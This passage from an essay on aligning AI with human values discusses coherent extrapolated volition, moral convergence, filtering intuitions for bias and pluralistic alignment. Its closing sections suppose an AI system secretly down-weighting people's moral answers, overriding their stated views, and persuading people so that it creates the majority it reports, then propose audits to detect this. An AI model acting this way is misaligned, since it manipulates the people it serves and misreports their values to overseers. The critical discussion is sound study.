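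For Yudkowsky, agreement also depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, not only on how many people share them. A weak and muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%. He gives no formula, but if the AI added up weighted preferences, each member of the smaller group would have to count more than six times as much. Strong emotion would give a wish more weight, whereas debunkers like Greene and Singer see the emotion behind some moral judgements as a reason to distrust them. So Yudkowsky's rule could give more weight to the responses that a debunker would discount, unless people would want the AI to discount them.

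Yudkowsky had second thoughts about these rules before he finished the essay. He came to see them mainly as guesses about how people might like to be governed, because he intended the whole procedure only as a starting point, which the AI should replace if humanity's predicted wishes favoured a different one.

### Would people agree if they knew more?

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues criticise what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time and information, and without bias or coercion, would eventually agree. They compare it to Euclid's claim about parallel lines, which mathematicians can accept or replace to get different but equally consistent geometries. Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, but the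 opinions are their own.

They see coherent extrapolated volition as a form of *mistake theory*, the blogger Scott Alexander's term for treating disagreements as errors. They prefer a version of *conflict theory*, on which people's interests and values often really conflict. They also think trying to find one correct set of values can become coercive, because it treats people who don't fit the chosen model as mistaken.

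This is partly unfair to Yudkowsky. He thought it "quite unlikely" that there was a single moral theory for everyone to discover, and he wanted the AI to stop, visibly and safely, if humanity's wishes were too chaotic to predict. He therefore doesn't assume complete agreement, though the AI would need some agreement to act on. He also gives predicted wishes priority over present ones, which worries Leibo and colleagues most.

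Leibo and colleagues cite research in which disagreements persisted despite more education, information and time to think. Many disagreements also remained after courses on the death penalty, but the courses lasted weeks, and Yudkowsky has in mind years of learning, thinking and growing up together. No experiment has come close to testing what people would believe after that.

There may not even be a single answer to what someone would believe. The transplant case and the veil of ignorance pushed people in opposite directions, so if such effects last, Fred's eventual views might depend on which he came across first. Yudkowsky would count this as spread and have the AI hold back, but if spread is common, the AI would have to do so on many of the questions people most want it to answer.

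*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a forum post, contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders how a mathematical game will end. With the right education, the hunter-gatherer might come to share the computer scientist's interests, but it is much less clear that this education would reveal what he had wanted all along.

Leibo and colleagues, however, go too far in the other direction when they say they don't assume convergence on any kind of question, even a factual one. Later, though, they distinguish disagreements that better information might resolve from those that come from incompatible values. They need this distinction because without it a system would treat the mistaken belief about bystanders as a difference in values.

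### The trend toward liberal values

History may seem to offer better evidence of convergence than any experiment. Over the past few centuries, many societies have moved towards liberal values, for example by abolishing slavery. The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that the best explanation is that people have come to recognise that liberalism is objectively correct. If he is right, an AI could expect people to agree even more as they learned more.

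Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, offers an explanation of convergence on liberalism that doesn't require anyone to discover moral truths. Many people adopt liberal values because they benefit from them. As societies become richer and more advanced, they also suppress violence more effectively, and their members empathise with each other more easily. Cofnas thinks that natural selection can explain empathy, so moral beliefs based on empathy are also open to a debunking argument. He concludes that convergence on liberalism supports neither moral realism nor anti-realism.

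Cofnas admits that naturalistic explanations of moral beliefs are speculative accounts of how those beliefs could have arisen. But even a possible explanation weakens the inference from agreement to truth. If prosperity makes people more liberal, an AI that predicted the wishes of richer and safer people might find much agreement, whether or not those people had learned anything about right and wrong.

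Yudkowsky wants to know what people would want, so he doesn't need to claim that their views match an independent moral truth. But he believes that morality has improved, and he wants the AI to find out which of today's normal practices people will later find as horrifying as we find slavery. On Cofnas's account, their horror wouldn't show that they were right. We would need a further reason to defer to them, such as already wishing we were more like them.

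Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, tried to make moral progress something that AI systems could learn. For each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, they trained two language models on texts from the period, almost all in English, to stand in for the people of the time. Other systems could then practise keeping up with changing values or predicting later ones. The researchers scored predictions by how closely they matched the values of later centuries, which assumes that later values are better.

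Their data suggest why extending past trends is risky. Religion was most prominent in the texts from the sixteenth century and declined sharply after the seventeenth. A system that extended the trend in 1600 would presumably have predicted that people would become more religious. Even a correct prediction of the decline wouldn't show that it was an improvement.

### Filtering intuitions for bias

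In *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions*, the philosophers Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević (2024) argue that AI systems should learn from moral intuitions instead of personal preferences, but without taking every intuition at face value. People often can't explain their intuitions, but they may still be responding to reasons. Strong intuitions also tend to be stable over time, which Cecchini and colleagues take as a sign that they express people's core values. Stability doesn't make an intuition correct, though, since prejudices can be stable too.

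The proposal has three steps. First, researchers collect intuitions in experiments that reduce bias. For example, they can warn people that the wording of a problem may influence them. They can make people less overconfident by telling them that a question is controversial or asking them to consider the opposite answer. To reduce racial prejudice, they can show people pictures of admired African Americans. Second, researchers look for reasons that support the intuitions and discuss them with other scholars. Third, any remaining disagreement goes to public debate and politics.

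Cecchini and colleagues call such a disagreement a *reasonable intuition conflict*. Both intuitions must be provably free of bias, have strong reasons behind them, and support different views of how an AI application could serve social cooperation. One of their examples is about marketing algorithms. Some people think consumers should be free to trade their personal data for benefits, while others want strict rules to protect privacy. The philosophers don't expect moral theory to settle every such conflict.

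Asking people to judge again under better conditions is better than halving the weight of their answers, because the researchers then accept what people say. But the new answers may not last. Cecchini and colleagues say the experimental setting frees people from prejudice temporarily, so a participant might return to her old answer the following week. A system that kept the new answer would then be acting on a view she no longer held.

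The filters may also leave most disagreements unchanged, because wording and irrelevant feelings have little effect on most moral intuitions. None of these methods can show whether disgust at the act itself is a bias or a response to something wrong.

Cecchini and colleagues consider the objection that their method is circular or manipulates people's opinions, because the researchers decide in advance what counts as bias. They answer that a liberal democracy must assume some moral norms, such as respect for human dignity, and science some standards of rationality. That is a good defence of reducing racial prejudice, but it wouldn't justify treating disgust at incest as a bias, because people can respect human dignity and reason well while disagreeing about incest.

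Julian Savulescu and colleagues make a similar proposal, called Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice. Policymakers would check public attitudes for prejudice and then look for policies supported both by those attitudes and by the major ethical theories. If people reach the same policy from different principles, nobody has to decide which principle is correct.

### Terms that all sides can accept

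Leibo and colleagues would replace the question of how to align AI with human values with the question "How can we live together?" They point out that societies don't need their members to agree about values. A woman can obey a court ruling she thinks is wrong because she accepts that the court had the right to make it. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues wrote in an earlier paper, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), that societies function despite disagreement "that cannot be argued away".

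They propose many AI systems suited to different settings, instead of one for everyone. A joke that is fine from a comedy-writing assistant may be unacceptable from a technical support assistant. Systems would therefore need information about their setting and would have to keep learning from people's approval and disapproval. Communities would help decide how their systems behave, and users, companies and regulators would share authority over those systems.

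Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, adopt the same design principles but want AI to help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. They worry that this could easily become paternalistic, particularly if a system promotes values its designers haven't disclosed, so they propose letting users decide. One person might want an assistant that simply follows her instructions, and another might ask for one that holds him to his long-term goals. The researchers call this consented guidance and contrast it with "technocratic imposition", where someone else sets the goals.

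These proposals work best when a choice mainly affects the people who make it. Sarma defends coherent extrapolated volition in a similar way, arguing that people don't have to agree if the outcome satisfies all of them. Two people who each want an apple have no conflict if there are two apples. But if someone thinks that abortion is killing, she objects to other people doing it, and it won't satisfy her that her own assistant refuses to help with an abortion if her neighbour's assistant will.

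Leibo and colleagues recognise that communities often make demands on outsiders, and give the example of a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. They expect negotiation, courts and legislatures to deal with such conflicts, and say that communities should set their own norms for AI within broader social constraints. The original disagreement can easily become a disagreement about those constraints. A settlement that every negotiator accepts can also be unfair to those who are absent, such as farmed animals or people not yet born.

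Greene (2002), in *The Terrible, Horrible, No Good, Very Bad Truth about Morality*, argues that people are less willing to compromise when each believes the moral truth is on her side. He recommends that people stop talking as if there were objective moral truths and discuss public questions in utilitarian terms instead. But these terms aren't neutral, because someone who thinks it wrong to push the man off the footbridge would have to give up her main objection before the discussion began.

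Cecchini and colleagues are more optimistic about moral thinking. They expect people to become more cooperative when researchers ask for a moral judgement rather than a personal preference, because morality helps people cooperate. Both views could be right about different questions. Thinking about fairness may help people share the cost of a new road, but people may become less willing to compromise on abortion when they think about the sanctity of life.

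### Informing people and overriding them

Suppose one of the 52 people condemns the act because it disgusts her. A system could inform her by explaining where the disgust probably came from, asking her again and recording whatever she says. It would be overriding her if she heard the explanation, said she still thought the act was wrong, and the system halved the weight of her answer anyway. If the system predicted that she would change her mind and never asked her, it would be hard to tell whether it was informing or overriding her, because she would have no chance to prove the prediction wrong.

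Yudkowsky accepts this distinction in dealings between people. If Fred says that he has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should leave it there, because people are bad at predicting what others would want and too fond of interfering. Yudkowsky is less strict about AI. He argues that if Fred made a dangerous wish and refused to hear why it was dangerous, a genie wouldn't be helping Fred by granting it.

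This is convincing when Fred is wrong about the facts, as with the diamond, because he will open box A, find it empty and wish that he had listened. Someone who condemns an act out of disgust may never have an experience like that. If a system predicts that she would abandon her view after long reflection, she can't check the prediction as Fred can. That is a good reason to defer to her more on moral questions than on factual ones.

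Most of the Czech students who read about the origin of disgust at incest still condemned the siblings, so a system that discounted such judgements would probably be overriding most of the people who hold them. Overriding a majority isn't always wrong. Many democracies do it to protect minorities, but through laws that people can read, challenge in court and campaign to change. Someone whose answer an AI system counts at half weight may never find out.

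Informing people isn't neutral either, because someone has to choose the facts. Eight people changed their minds when they learned that the act doesn't injure bystanders. A different fact, perhaps that the act often leads to addiction, might have moved eight people the other way. One safeguard would be to let supporters of each side choose some of the facts and challenge the other side's claims.

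### When a system creates the agreement it reports

A system that can inform people can also persuade them, as the experiments on political opinions showed, and false claims may work as well as true ones. Suppose that a system discusses the act with the 52 people who condemn it and persuades ten of them to permit it. It can then truthfully report that 58 of the 100 people would permit the act. If it had instead persuaded ten of the 48 who permit the act to condemn it, it could have truthfully reported that 62 would condemn it, so the majority would depend on which side the system had taken.

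The same thing could happen gradually, without anyone intending it. Qiu and colleagues warn of *value lock-in*, in which AI systems learn people's present values and repeat them back, making those values harder to change. They simulated this with an AI system and a language model that stood in for humans, each learning from the other. The simulation can show how such a loop might work, but not how strongly it would affect real people.

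As an example with invented numbers, suppose that an AI system adopts the majority view on a moral question, and that each year 5% of the remaining minority come to accept that view from talking to it. A majority of 52 to 48 would grow to about 54 to 46 after one year and 71 to 29 after ten, though nobody had learned a new fact or heard a new argument. Laukkonen and colleagues report that more than a billion people use AI systems such as chatbots every month, so even a small effect on each person could matter.

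Developers could check for this by regularly surveying the views of a random sample of people who don't use the system. They could also have one version of the system argue for the act and another argue against it, then survey everyone again several months later. If people's answers still depended on which version they had talked to, the developers would know that the system had partly created the values it was supposed to learn.
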